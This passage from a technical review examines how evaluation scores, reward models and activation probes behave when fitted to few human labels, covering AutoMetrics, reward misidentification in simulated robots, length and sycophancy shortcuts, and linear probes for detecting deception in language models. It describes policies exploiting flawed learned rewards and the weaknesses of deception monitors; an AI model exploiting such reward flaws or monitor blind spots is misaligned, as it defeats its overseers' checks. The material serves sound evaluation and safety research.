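With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics led on all five tasks among the methods that used the same model or none. Its margin was large on product descriptions, where it scored 0.382, 40% above the single judge's 0.272. (The abstract reports a 33.4% improvement, which doesn't match these figures.) On chat and code, it was less than 0.01 above the next-best method. DnA-Eval, in which a language model invents three criteria and chooses their weights, almost matched AutoMetrics on travel plans without using any ratings.

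The two flexible models did badly, as one would expect with few ratings, but neither test was fair. The boosted trees did not have access to the generated measures, which may partly explain their poor results. ModernBERT, a small language model, trained for three passes over 37 travel plans in batches of 16. This gave it nine updates, which is probably too few to learn much.

AutoMetrics failed on travel plans when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Its correlation was −0.034 (reported interval ±0.17), compared with 0.199 from simply asking GPT-4o-mini for a grade, so fitting to the ratings apparently lowered the correlation.

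The reported intervals understate the uncertainty. They cover five runs, and the best existing measure has an interval of ±0.00, which suggests that every run used the same split of the data. If so, the intervals leave out the variation due to which outputs landed in the test set. With 37 of 72 travel plans used for training, at most 35 remained for testing. A τ measured on 35 cases typically varies by about 0.12 by chance, so the lead of 0.365 over 0.276 on that task could easily be luck.

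### Choosing and fitting on the same ratings

The failure on travel plans is what one would expect from choosing among many measures with few ratings. Suppose 30 measures are all unrelated to the ratings and to each other. With 37 ratings, the best measure will still have a correlation of about 0.38 with the ratings, positive or negative, and a PLS combination of the best five will fit the ratings with a correlation of nearly 0.6. With 80 ratings, the combination's correlation is still about 0.42. In both cases, its correlation with ratings of new outputs would be zero.

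Narrowing 30 measures to five is therefore a large part of the fitting, even though only five weights appear in the final report. Refitting on those five doesn't correct for the selection, because each PLS weight depends only on its own measure's correlation with the ratings. The refit changes the weights' overall scale but not their proportions.

The ratings were also used before the regression. The language model saw rated outputs when it proposed the criteria, and the prompt was tuned to fit the ratings. The judge with examples is the clearest risk. In one run on travel plans, its prompt contained nine rated plans, about a quarter of the training set. Unless the program leaves those plans out of the regression, the judge can copy their ratings and get too much weight.

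Ryan and colleagues saw in their development data that adding weak measures did harm. The next table compares the two smallest training sets with two of the larger ones.

| Task | Training examples | Existing measures only | Generated measures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 37 | 0.258 | 0.433 | 0.329 |
| Products | 57 | 0.389 | 0.503 | 0.474 |
| Chat | larger | 0.376 | 0.308 | 0.387 |
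| Code | larger | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.152 |

Adding the existing measures lowered the correlation by 0.104 on travel plans and by 0.029 on product descriptions, though the second drop is within the variation between runs. Ryan and colleagues think that weak measures had spurious correlations with the ratings in the small samples, which larger samples filtered out. Their program now uses only generated measures when it has fewer than 80 training examples. This is a sensible form of regularisation because it restricts the candidate measures before anyone checks how well they fit.

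They also varied the training set from 5 to 160 examples for simplification and from 5 to 640 for chat and code. Performance levelled off at about 80 examples in all three. With fewer, most of the drop in performance came from the variance of fitting a regression to so few ratings.

The combined score can stop improving at 80 ratings and still be poor. Once the variance has gone, the remaining error is bias, which comes from imperfect measures and from combining them by their separate correlations. On code suggestions, the method levelled off at a low correlation, and hundreds more ratings did not raise it. A developer who has reached the plateau would do better to look for new measures or switch to a method that can use more labels.

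How many measures to keep is unclear. The best number was ten for simplification, one for chat, three for product descriptions and twenty for both code and travel. The default of five is a compromise between accuracy and the cost of running the measures. Keeping several makes the result steadier. On product descriptions, the top measure alone gave 0.353 ± 0.23 across runs, while the top five gave 0.474 ± 0.03.

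In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) split the ratings into three groups so that none is reused: one to order the judges, one to fit each way of combining them, and one to choose among the fitted combinations. The possible loss from the final choice grows in proportion to √(log C / n), where C is the number of candidates and n is the number of ratings used to make that choice. Doubling the candidates from 21 to 42 raises the possible loss by 11%, while cutting the ratings from 80 to 20 doubles it.

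They compared simple combinations of seven judges, such as averages and ridge regressions, with a table that stores a separate prediction for every pattern of verdicts. Seven yes/no judges can produce 128 patterns, so with 80 ratings many patterns would have no ratings. The simple combinations had lower squared error in 16 of 20 pairings of dataset and label budget, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The table did better on artificial data in which the answer depended on six judges jointly, once there were enough labels to fill it.

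Dividing 80 ratings three ways leaves about 27 for each task, which is very few. The alternative is cross-validation that repeats the whole procedure in each fold, including the step where a language model reads the ratings and proposes criteria. This takes more computing but uses every rating for both fitting and testing.

### Ruling out negative weights

People often know the right sign of a weight before they see any ratings. For example, a high score from a judge that grades factual accuracy should count in an answer's favour. Requiring weights to be non-negative is a form of regularisation with no strength to tune. With least squares, it prevents the problem in the clarity and brevity example, where one measure often gets a large positive weight and the other a negative one.

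The rule works differently in AutoMetrics because a PLS weight has the same sign as the measure's own correlation with the ratings. The rule therefore removes measures that correlate negatively with the ratings but keeps those that are harmful only in combination with other measures. For example, brevity in the last row of the ridge table gets a positive weight from PLS and would be kept.

With small samples, the rule can also remove good measures. If a measure's true correlation is 0.1, its correlation in a sample of 37 will be negative about 27% of the time. For a true correlation of 0.3, this falls to about 3%.

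AutoMetrics picks the five measures with the largest weights, regardless of sign, and then removes those with negative weights. A measure that is later removed can therefore take a place that a useful one would have filled. Removing the negatively weighted measures first would avoid this.

A strong negative correlation is also worth investigating, because either the sample is misleading or the raters dislike something the developer thought they wanted. Existing measures are exempt from the rule, since some can reasonably count against an output. In one run on simplified sentences, a measure of paraphrase quality got a weight of −1.61, nearly as large in magnitude as the positive weights. Raters may have preferred simplifications that dropped details, which would lower the paraphrase score, but the weight alone can't confirm that.

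### Using the score to improve an agent

Ryan and colleagues also used AutoMetrics to improve an AI agent that handles requests from simulated airline customers in a benchmark called τ-bench. They split the benchmark's 50 tasks evenly between training and testing, and ran the agent eight times on each training task. They used the benchmark's pass or fail results in place of human ratings.

Two of the five selected measures had negative weights and were dropped. The other three graded whether the agent applied membership benefits correctly, passed difficult cases to a human and followed the airline's policy. When two of the five strongest correlations have the wrong sign, a good part of the selection is probably noise. The 200 runs also contain much less information than 200 independent ratings, because they cover only 25 tasks and the settings allowed little variation between repeated runs.

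An optimiser called GEPA then rewrote the agent's prompts to raise its score. After 2,000 runs, the agent's success rate on the test tasks rose from 60% to 72% ± 6 points when GEPA optimised for AutoMetrics, and to 68% ± 11 points when it optimised for the benchmark's true result.

The abstract describes the two as having "equal effect", but the intervals are too wide to establish that. A difference of 4 points is one task out of 25, and the intervals come from five trials on the same test tasks, so they don't reflect the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The experiment does support the more modest claim that a score with a τ of only 0.247 with the true result was good enough to guide some improvement under fairly mild optimisation. Rewriting prompts changes an agent much less than reinforcement learning does, so this is weak evidence about whether the score would still work under stronger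 optimisation.

In a separate robustness test, AutoMetrics gave lower scores to deliberately degraded outputs in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the dataset. This is useful, but a degraded output probably gets worse on several measures at once. Outputs that improve on one measure while getting worse on another would be a harder test for a score that combines correlated measures.

### What the weights say about people

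AutoMetrics reports its weights as percentages of importance, and Ryan and colleagues say these weights reveal what users value. The product description example in the 2026 conference version of *AutoMetrics* lists five measures with shares of 26.3%, 23.6%, 19.9%, 15.3% and 14.9%.

These percentages are the measures' separate correlations with the ratings, rescaled to add up to 100%. If the five correlations average 0.3, the top measure's correlation is 0.39 and the bottom one's is 0.22. With 57 ratings, chance typically moves each correlation by about 0.12, so the measures could well rank in a different order on another batch of ratings.

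The weights often barely differ. In the run on simplified sentences, they ranged from 1.61 to 1.71 in absolute value. The two largest weights for travel plans, 0.196 and 0.193, belonged to two versions of the same criterion, "cultural and local integration" and "cultural and local experiences". Someone adding up the percentages would conclude that local culture matters twice as much as if the language model had proposed it only once.

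Even the product-description weights would rank the outputs almost identically to a plain average of the five chosen measures, which requires no estimate of their relative importance. If the measures were uncorrelated, the weighted score and the plain average would have a correlation of 0.976, and positive correlations between the measures would raise it. The ratings were therefore useful mostly for choosing the measures.

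A large weight on a criterion also doesn't show that raters responded to that criterion. Travel plans with more local detail, for example, may simply be longer and more careful. The next section covers features that predict ratings for reasons like this. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which fits weights to the criteria behind judges' preferences, cautions that a linear model can predict judgements well even if nobody combines the criteria linearly. It adds that one set of weights can't represent someone who cares about brevity in a weather report but not in a legal explanation.

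The weights are still useful for deciding what to test. If a product-description score depends heavily on formatting, a developer can show raters pairs that differ only in formatting. This isolates the effect of formatting, which wasn't possible with the original ratings.

### Calibrating one measure at a time

*SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta et al., 2026) avoids most of the collinearity by asking people about each quality separately. The system compares two Japanese versions of an English recording. Three listeners judged each of 315 comparisons on speaker similarity, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio artifacts, choosing A, B or a tie for each quality, and also picked an overall winner.

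For each quality, Huo and colleagues tested several acoustic measurements by five-fold cross-validation, keeping all comparisons from the same source in one fold. They kept a measurement only if it predicted the listeners' verdicts (A, B or tie) on the left-out fold better than the overall frequencies of those verdicts did. The scores are macro-F1, which averages an accuracy-like score for each verdict, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

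| Quality | Guessing from frequencies | With the chosen measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Emotion | 19.2 | 36.0 |
| Timing | 18.6 | 54.7 |
| Pronunciation | 26.7 | 50.6 |
| Artifacts | — | none was better |

They then fitted a logistic regression with an L2 penalty for each of the four remaining qualities, to predict the probabilities of A, tie and B from the gap between the two recordings. Each regression fits only a few parameters to 315 comparisons, so the risk of overfitting is small at this stage. *DIAL* (2026), another recent system for calibrating LLM judges, likewise needs fewer human labels because it lets human preferences vary only along a few learned directions instead of fitting an independent score for every item.

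Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the probabilities as hints, which it can override after listening to the recordings. On 290 new comparisons, the hints raised its macro-F1 on the separate qualities by 6.3 points, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 9.4. Gemini had called a tie only 19.8% of the time, compared with 55.1% for listeners, and the hints closed much of that gap. Huo and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the test recordings, so unlike the intervals for AutoMetrics, they account for chance variation in the test set.

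The gain on the separate qualities was 6.8 points on the comparisons used for calibration and almost as large on new ones. Accuracy on the overall verdict rose by 3.2 points on the calibration comparisons but fell by 1.5 points on the new ones, with an interval of −7.0 to 4.0. Results from the calibration set alone would have suggested that the overall verdict had improved too.

"About 300 comparisons" understates the human effort this approach needs, because three listeners each give six verdicts on 315 comparisons, for a total of 5,670. But those verdicts show which quality a listener was responding to, which 80 overall grades cannot do.

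The same data suggest that the quality of the measures matters more than their weights. When Huo and colleagues added up the listeners' own verdicts on the five qualities with equal weights, the total predicted the overall winner with 93.0% accuracy in cross-validation. Some of that agreement may come from listeners adjusting their separate verdicts to match an overall impression. Even so, equal weights were nearly enough when the measures were good, and a developer with 80 ratings will probably gain more from finding one better measure than from fitting the weights of five mediocre ones more carefully.

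## Features that predict human labels without causing them

A feature can predict people's judgements even if nobody cares about it. If careful travel plans tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and a system trained on its scores may write more without planning any better.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They use "reward misidentification" to describe cases where a learned reward predicts held-out preferences well but produces a policy that scores poorly on the true reward.

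### Causal, nuisance and unobserved features

Their causal diagram divides the features of a robot's behaviour into three groups:

- Causal features, x, affect the true reward, which in turn determines what the annotator prefers.
- Nuisance features, z, have no effect on the true reward. They can still be correlated with x, either because the two share a cause or because of how someone collected the data.
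- Unobserved features, u, affect the true reward but are missing from the reward model's input.

Annotators' mistakes also affect the preferences. The training data contain x, z and the preferences, but no information about which features matter. Giving weight to z lowers the comparison loss if it improves the predictions.

### Accurate rewards, failed robots

The main experiments used three tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth on a spoon, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the person's arm. Tien and colleagues recorded 40, 120 or 324 episodes of a trained robot that acted at random some of the time. They compared every pair of episodes, which gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons, and chose the winners using a known true reward, so the labels contained no mistakes. The test set had 1,770 comparisons from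 60 other episodes.

| Task | Training comparisons | Test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5.3% | 82.7% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
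| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | 97.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every row, the learned reward gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to the policy trained on the true reward. The policies trained on the learned reward had therefore optimised it successfully, and the error was in the reward.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training episodes, high speed correlated with slightly higher reward, so the model had learned a small positive weight on speed. This weight has little effect while speeds stay in their usual range, but a policy can raise the predicted reward substantially by spinning the arm many times faster.

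The Feeding robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In nearly all the recorded episodes, the spoon approached from the front, where moving further in that direction always brought it closer to the mouth. The model had learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness. The misleading feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, was causal, but the model used it in the wrong way.

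More data helped a lot on Feeding and very little on the other two tasks. It also helped on Half Cheetah, a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. The reward learned from 52,326 Half Cheetah comparisons ranked the better policy first.

Regularisation did not prevent the failures. All of these reward models used a ridge penalty and early stopping, both tuned on validation data. Validation data contain the same correlations as the training data, so they give no reason to choose a penalty that stops the model from relying on those correlations.

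### What made matters worse

Removing nuisance features from the input greatly improved the Reacher policy, and performance fell almost linearly as more of them were added back. Removing them didn't help on Feeding, as one would expect when the misleading feature is causal.

When Tien and colleagues simulated an annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model, a small amount of label noise made the policies much worse, even though test accuracy stayed high. Under 3% of the labels were wrong. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%, and adding more noisy comparisons seemed to make the problem worse.

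A larger network wasn't reliably better, and on the smallest dataset it was worse. In one test, Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards, ignoring differences that don't affect the best policy. The larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than the smaller network's on the training episodes (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it in the situations the trained policies reached (0.707 against 0.598).

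Hiding causal features had the clearest effect. When the Feeding reward model received no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded 4.0% of the time. When the reward model received all the causal features, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time. This is far above the results in the table, so the settings must have differed. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so the failures came from withholding that information from the reward model.

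Two further remedies failed in preliminary tests. Penalising the policy for KL divergence from the training data made performance worse, because the policy learned to exploit the network that estimated the divergence. Success rates also remained poor after 50 rounds of collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's behaviour. Fresh labels had fixed the Pong player in the 2017 project, so they work in some cases but not all.

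These results come from simulated tasks with small networks, and each is based on three runs. They are good evidence that a learned reward can have high held-out accuracy and still be useless, but weaker evidence about how often this happens.

### Why more labels may not help

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to pick up a large box. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always chooses the large red one.

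If size and colour each have the value 1 for the large red box and 0 for the small blue one, the gap in reward between the boxes is the sum of the two weights. Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) therefore have the same loss on every comparison of the boxes. More labels reduce variance and can determine the sum, but no number of them can show how to divide it between size and colour.

A ridge penalty splits the total weight equally between size and colour, as (1, 1), so the model scores a large blue box and a small red box equally. If three nuisance features follow size, ridge gives all four features the same weight, and size accounts for a quarter of the reward. With size and colour alone, if colour runs from 0 to 3 while size runs from 0 to 1, colour accounts for 90% of the reward gap between a large red box and a small blue one, and the model prefers a small red box to a large blue one.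 These results are the same whichever feature the person cares about.

When the correlation is strong but imperfect, some comparisons separate the features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that reliable estimates then need a lot of data. Enough data would give the nuisance feature a weight of zero, provided the model measures the cause accurately.

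Collecting more ratings often doesn't stop a reward model from relying on features that predict human labels without causing them. Suppose that quality has variance 1, that a model sees quality only through a measurement with added noise of variance 1, and that length has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. With unlimited ratings, least squares gives the noisy measurement a weight of 0.43 and length a weight of 0.29. That is the best possible prediction while the correlation holds, because length carries information about quality that the measurement misses. But a policy can then gain 0.29 points for each standard deviation of padding. Hiding the food from the Feeding robot similarly made the reward model put more weight on joint angles and other features with no bearing on the true reward.

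### Length and style in language models

Nuisance features are hard to remove from text because a language model's hidden states reflect an answer's length, tone and formatting along with its content. Leaving length out of a list of inputs therefore removes very little information about it.

The people who supply labels can also create correlations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine a service whose users write the prompts and judge the answers. Medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like those answers because of their own expertise. A reward model trained on these choices may learn to reward jargon for all users. Assigning prompts to annotators at random would remove the correlation between annotators' expertise and the prompts they judge.

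Length is an awkward case because a longer answer is sometimes better. A proof with all its steps, for example, is longer than one with gaps. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that the best length depends on the task, with summaries needing to be more concise than stories. So developers want a reward that takes length into account but doesn't rise when an answer gets longer and nothing else about it improves.

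### Comparisons that break the correlation

The most direct remedy is the one suggested earlier for formatting, which is to collect comparisons that differ only in the suspected nuisance. In the box example, someone could show two boxes of the same size in different colours and record a tie. For squared error plus k times the sum of squared weights, m such ties give

weight on colour = weight on size × k / (m + k).

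With k = 1, nine ties cut the weight on colour to a tenth of the weight on size.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) creates extra training pairs for text reward models without extra human labels. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a prompt, then rewrites answers to change mainly one of them. These rewrites can accidentally change style too, so the method adds pairs labelled as ties. It takes two answers to the same prompt, attaches them to an unrelated prompt and labels them equally good, since neither is now relevant. The ties train a model that rewards bullet points to stop doing so in irrelevant answers. They don't cover relevant answers, so whether the model stops there too depends on how it generalises.

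Hwang and colleagues ask annotators for a reason instead, such as "because it picks up the large box". Their method turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, and does the same for each robot episode, φ. It then splits the episode's numbers into a part that points along ψ,

(φ·ψ / |ψ|²) × ψ,

and a remainder. Training requires the reward from the first part to explain the preference, and discourages the remainder from doing so. When the researchers swapped the colours at test time, accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the methods they compared it with. A sentence of explanation takes little longer than a choice between two options. The approach does rely on people knowing why they chose as they did, which is easier with boxes than with essays.

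All these methods require a person or a language model to specify which features matter or which don't. The comparisons are also harder to construct for text than for boxes. Adding a hundred words to an answer without changing its content usually makes it worse, so an annotator who prefers the short version may be objecting to the padding.

### Penalties on named features

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, leave the comparisons as they are and change the loss. They measure each answer's length and variety of vocabulary with simple rules, and have GPT-4o score qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. Their loss is

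−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂ × Σ (correlation between the reward and a named feature)².

K lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the two answers have similar features, so the first term requires a slightly wider reward gap when length and tone can't explain the choice. Even with λ₁ at its maximum of 0.1, such a comparison has only about 5% more influence than one with very different features, if both start from equal rewards. The second term, which penalises correlation across all the answers in a batch, probably accounts for most of the method's effect.

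With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method scored 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 87.0 for GRM and 83.6 for ordinary training. On RM-Bench it scored 71.0, compared with 70.1 for the next-best model. The gains over the best alternatives are small, Ye and colleagues give no error bars, and the other models in the RM-Bench comparison were trained on different data. The training set had about 796,000 comparisons, so the results don't show how the penalty works with a few hundred.

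Ye and colleagues also report that their rewards barely correlate with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench. Yet their model chose correctly in only 46.9% of the hard pairs, where style favours the worse answer, and in 90.6% of the easy ones. The runner-up scored 46.6% and 89.0%, so the method hardly changed reliance on style within pairs. This may be partly because it didn't penalise formatting.

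A reward model can also satisfy the penalty while still favouring longer answers. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words with rewards of 0.5 and 1.5, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words with rewards of 0 and 1. The correlation between length and reward across the four answers is zero, but the longer answer scores one point higher for both prompts. As with the centring penalties described earlier, shifting both of a prompt's rewards by the same amount can satisfy the penalty without changing how the answers rank. Penalising the correlation between the gap in reward and the gap in length between each prompt's two answers would prevent this.

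Penalties also do harm when the penalised feature is desirable. If length has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, a perfect reward would also correlate with length, so it would be penalised. The best reward that is uncorrelated with length has a correlation of 0.87 with quality, or 0.60 if length and quality have a correlation of 0.8. The features that Ye and colleagues extract include creativity and helpfulness, and penalising those too would push the reward away from things that users want.

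*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to separate causal from non-causal information inside the reward model. The average reward that the model gave to preferred maths answers barely changed with their length. When the researchers planted a sycophantic phrase in the data as a shortcut, accuracy fell by an average of 1.7 points on familiar data and 1.1 on unfamiliar data. These are good results, but the researchers acknowledge that their method benefits from knowing the shortcuts in advance, and length and sycophancy are already well-known shortcuts to test for.

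### Adding the features and inspecting the model

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) give the reward model four extra inputs: length, toxicity, whether the answer is a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this raised the AUC of the best of ten models from 0.74 to 0.84. Toxicity alone raised it to 0.80 and length alone to 0.77, even though preferred answers were only about 16 characters longer on average.

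The gain doesn't show that the model relies on better reasons, because the test data came from the same source as the training data and a nuisance feature would raise the AUC in the same way. The refusal detector flagged 72% to 73% of both preferred and rejected answers, a rate so high that it probably picked up something broader than refusals.

One advantage of separate inputs is that a developer can see and change their weights. In principle, a developer could train with length as an input and then score every answer as if it had the same length. But the text part of the model may still reward length, and Oprea and Bâra did not test this.

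Oprea and Bâra inspected their model with SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each input, and LIME, which alters the words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. For a preferred answer about drinking to relieve stress, "alcohol" had the largest positive SHAP contribution, 0.72, ahead of "mindfulness" at 0.29. They conclude that the model rewards the supportive context around the word. That may be right, but these methods only show what the model responds to, so a person has to judge whether it matches what the annotators cared about.

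Spotting such features is easier when people know what a correct reward looks like. Tien and colleagues plotted the learned reward in the Feeding task against the spoon's position and found that it kept rising behind the head, where it should have started to fall. Watching the robot would have revealed the same mistake in seconds. It is much harder to tell from a few answers that a language model writes slightly too much or agrees slightly too often.

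Inspection is still useful for finding suspect features, which the other two remedies require. If a reward model seems to favour bullet points, a developer can add them to twenty existing answers and compare the scores before and after. This requires no human labels. People then only need to judge whether the bullet points improved the answers whose scores changed a lot.

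## Linear probes trained on a handful of labelled activations

A language model's answer may not reveal that the model is being deceptive, so some developers train probes to look for signs of deception in its activations. Confirmed cases may be very rare, while each text supplies thousands of activations. Google's Gemma-2-9b, for instance, has 3,584 activations per token at each layer, so a linear probe on one layer has 3,584 weights to fit, even if it is trained on only ten labelled texts.

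Linear probes, like the linear heads of reward models, are almost guaranteed to fit so few labels perfectly. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes on an image-recognition network to detect 148 concepts such as horses and cars. Each probe had 50 training images with the concept and 50 without, and all the probes separated these images perfectly. On new images, their average accuracy was 81%.

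They then trained a second probe for each concept using only images without the concept. For horses, they collected horse-free images that the original probe had misclassified as horses, labelled them "horse", and trained the new probe to distinguish them from other horse-free images. These probes still classified real examples with 74% accuracy on average. Most of the original probes' accuracy above chance could therefore have come from surroundings such as grass and hay, which are nuisance features, like length in a reward model.

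### Three ways to choose the weights

A linear probe flags a text if w·x, the weighted sum of its activations, exceeds a threshold. The simplest choice of w is the difference between the class means,

w = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ is the average activation list of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negatives. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used this to separate true statements from false ones, and called it mass-mean probing.

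Class means ignore how activations vary together within each class. Linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, corrects for this with

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations after subtracting each example's own class mean.

Suppose one activation responds to both dishonesty and formal language, while another responds only to formal language. Within each class, both are normally distributed with variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Dishonesty raises the first by 1 on average. The class-mean probe uses only the first activation and has an AUC of 0.76. The discriminant weights the first and second activations in the ratio 1 to −0.9, which removes most of the variation due to formality and raises the AUC to 0.95.

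If the correlation disappears when the probe is used, subtracting the second activation only adds noise. The discriminant's AUC falls to 0.70, while the class-mean probe's stays at 0.76. Marks and Tegmark therefore applied the covariance correction only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements.

The third common method is logistic regression with a ridge penalty. If the classes are separable, its direction approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. The maximum-margin direction leaves the widest gap between the classes and depends only on the examples nearest the boundary.

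### Why few labels leave the covariance without an inverse

With n labelled examples in two classes, the deviations from the class means span at most n − 2 directions, because the deviations within each class sum to zero and the last one follows from the others. Ten labels therefore give variance in at most eight of the 3,584 directions, and the sample variance in the rest is exactly zero. A single positive example adds nothing to the within-class covariance, because it equals its own class mean. One positive and 1,750 negatives would still leave at least 1,835 directions with no variance.

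Inverting the covariance means dividing by the variance along each principal direction, which is impossible when some variances are zero. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, avoid the problem by adding a penalty λ to every variance:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

If the class means differ by δ along a principal direction with variance d, the weight there is δ/(d + λ). The table shows these weights when δ is 1 in every direction, each divided by the weight in an empty direction.

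| Penalty λ | Direction with variance 10 | Direction with variance 1 | Direction with no variance in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1 |

With a tiny penalty, the probe relies almost entirely on directions in which the training examples within each class happen not to vary. All the training positives then get practically the same score, and all the training negatives get another. Almost any labels would produce this clean separation, so it doesn't show that the probe has found a real feature. New examples do vary in those directions, so their scores scatter.

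With a very large penalty, the differences in variance stop mattering and the weights become proportional to the class-mean difference, which is also where ridge regression ends up, as in AutoMetrics. The same is true of logistic regression. A heavy penalty keeps the weights near zero, so the predicted probability for every example is close to π, the share of positives. The direction in which the n labels then pull the weights is

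Σ (y − π)x = nπ(1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋),

where the sum runs over the examples. A class-mean probe is therefore an extreme case of shrinkage. It may ignore useful information about variance, but it has no penalty to tune, which is a real advantage when there are three positives.

Penalty values do not transfer between models. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average within-class variance of an activation was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. Without rescaling, a penalty of λ = 1 would make the probe nearly a class-mean probe in Llama but have little effect on the better-covered directions in Gemma. They therefore measure λ in multiples of the average variance.

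Some researchers restrict the covariance in other ways. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) computes the correction using only the 200 principal components with the most variance, which loses any part of the concept outside those components. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) keeps each activation's own variance but shrinks the covariances between activations towards zero. When the behaviour is rare, a developer could also estimate the covariance from unlabelled text, since nearly all of that text will be negative. This assumes that positives vary in much the same way as ordinary text.

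### How much the choice of direction matters

The three methods can produce very different weights. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would follow its system prompt or the user when the two conflicted. All three methods separated the classes cleanly, but the average cosine similarity (1 for directions along the same line, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.022 between the class-mean and discriminant directions, 0.069 between the class-mean and logistic regression directions, and 0.296 between the discriminant and logistic regression directions. But in Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' image network, the class-mean and logistic regression directions were surprisingly similar.

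A difference in the spread of the activations may explain this. The covariance correction changes nothing if the activations vary equally in every direction, but if a few directions vary much more than the others, class means can give them large weights that the discriminant removes.

A probe can also detect a concept without finding the direction the model uses to represent it. Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding each probe's direction to the activations of Llama 2 models as they judged false statements about Spanish words. With probes trained on statements about cities, the class-mean direction moved the 13-billion-parameter model's answers 77% of the way from "false" to "true", while the logistic direction moved them only 13%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58% and 55%.

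Sadeghi and Becker studied the whole range of directions between the discriminant and class means, for truthfulness and sentiment in three newer models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that changed the models' behaviour most were closer to class means than the directions that detected the concept best. The weights of a good detector are thus a poor guide to how the model represents the concept, but a monitor only has to detect the concept, so some covariance correction may still be worthwhile.

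### A few positives and many negatives

A company monitoring an AI system might have three confirmed examples of deception and millions of ordinary conversations. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, written for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether the extra negative examples help. They trained probes with as few as one positive example.

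For the spam task, the probes used Gemma-2-9b's activations on emails from the Enron-Spam dataset, with 1,750 negative examples. For the honesty task, they used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations on the MASK benchmark, with 340 negative examples. MASK uses a neutral question to elicit a model's belief, then pressures the model to answer dishonestly. For example, a prompt might mention that the user's boss thinks the Eiffel Tower dates from 1905.

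Tyagi and Heimersheim compared 13 kinds of probe, repeating each test with ten random draws of the data. Some probes were logistic regressions on the activations or on features from a sparse autoencoder (explained later in this section). Others used cosine similarity to compare an example with the two class means, or learned which tokens to emphasise.

The linear probes used a ridge penalty and the autoencoder probes an L1 penalty. Both penalties were fixed in advance at the software's default strength rather than tuned, because someone with a handful of positives can't spare any for validation. Both kinds of probe weighted the classes equally, so one positive counted as much as 1,750 negatives together.

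The table shows how much the extra negatives helped compared with using equal numbers of positives and negatives, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUC. Recall is the share of positives caught at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

| Task | Positives | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
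| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, probes trained on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages, probes trained on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives clearly helped with one to ten positives, and their effect on AUC almost disappeared with 50 to 150.

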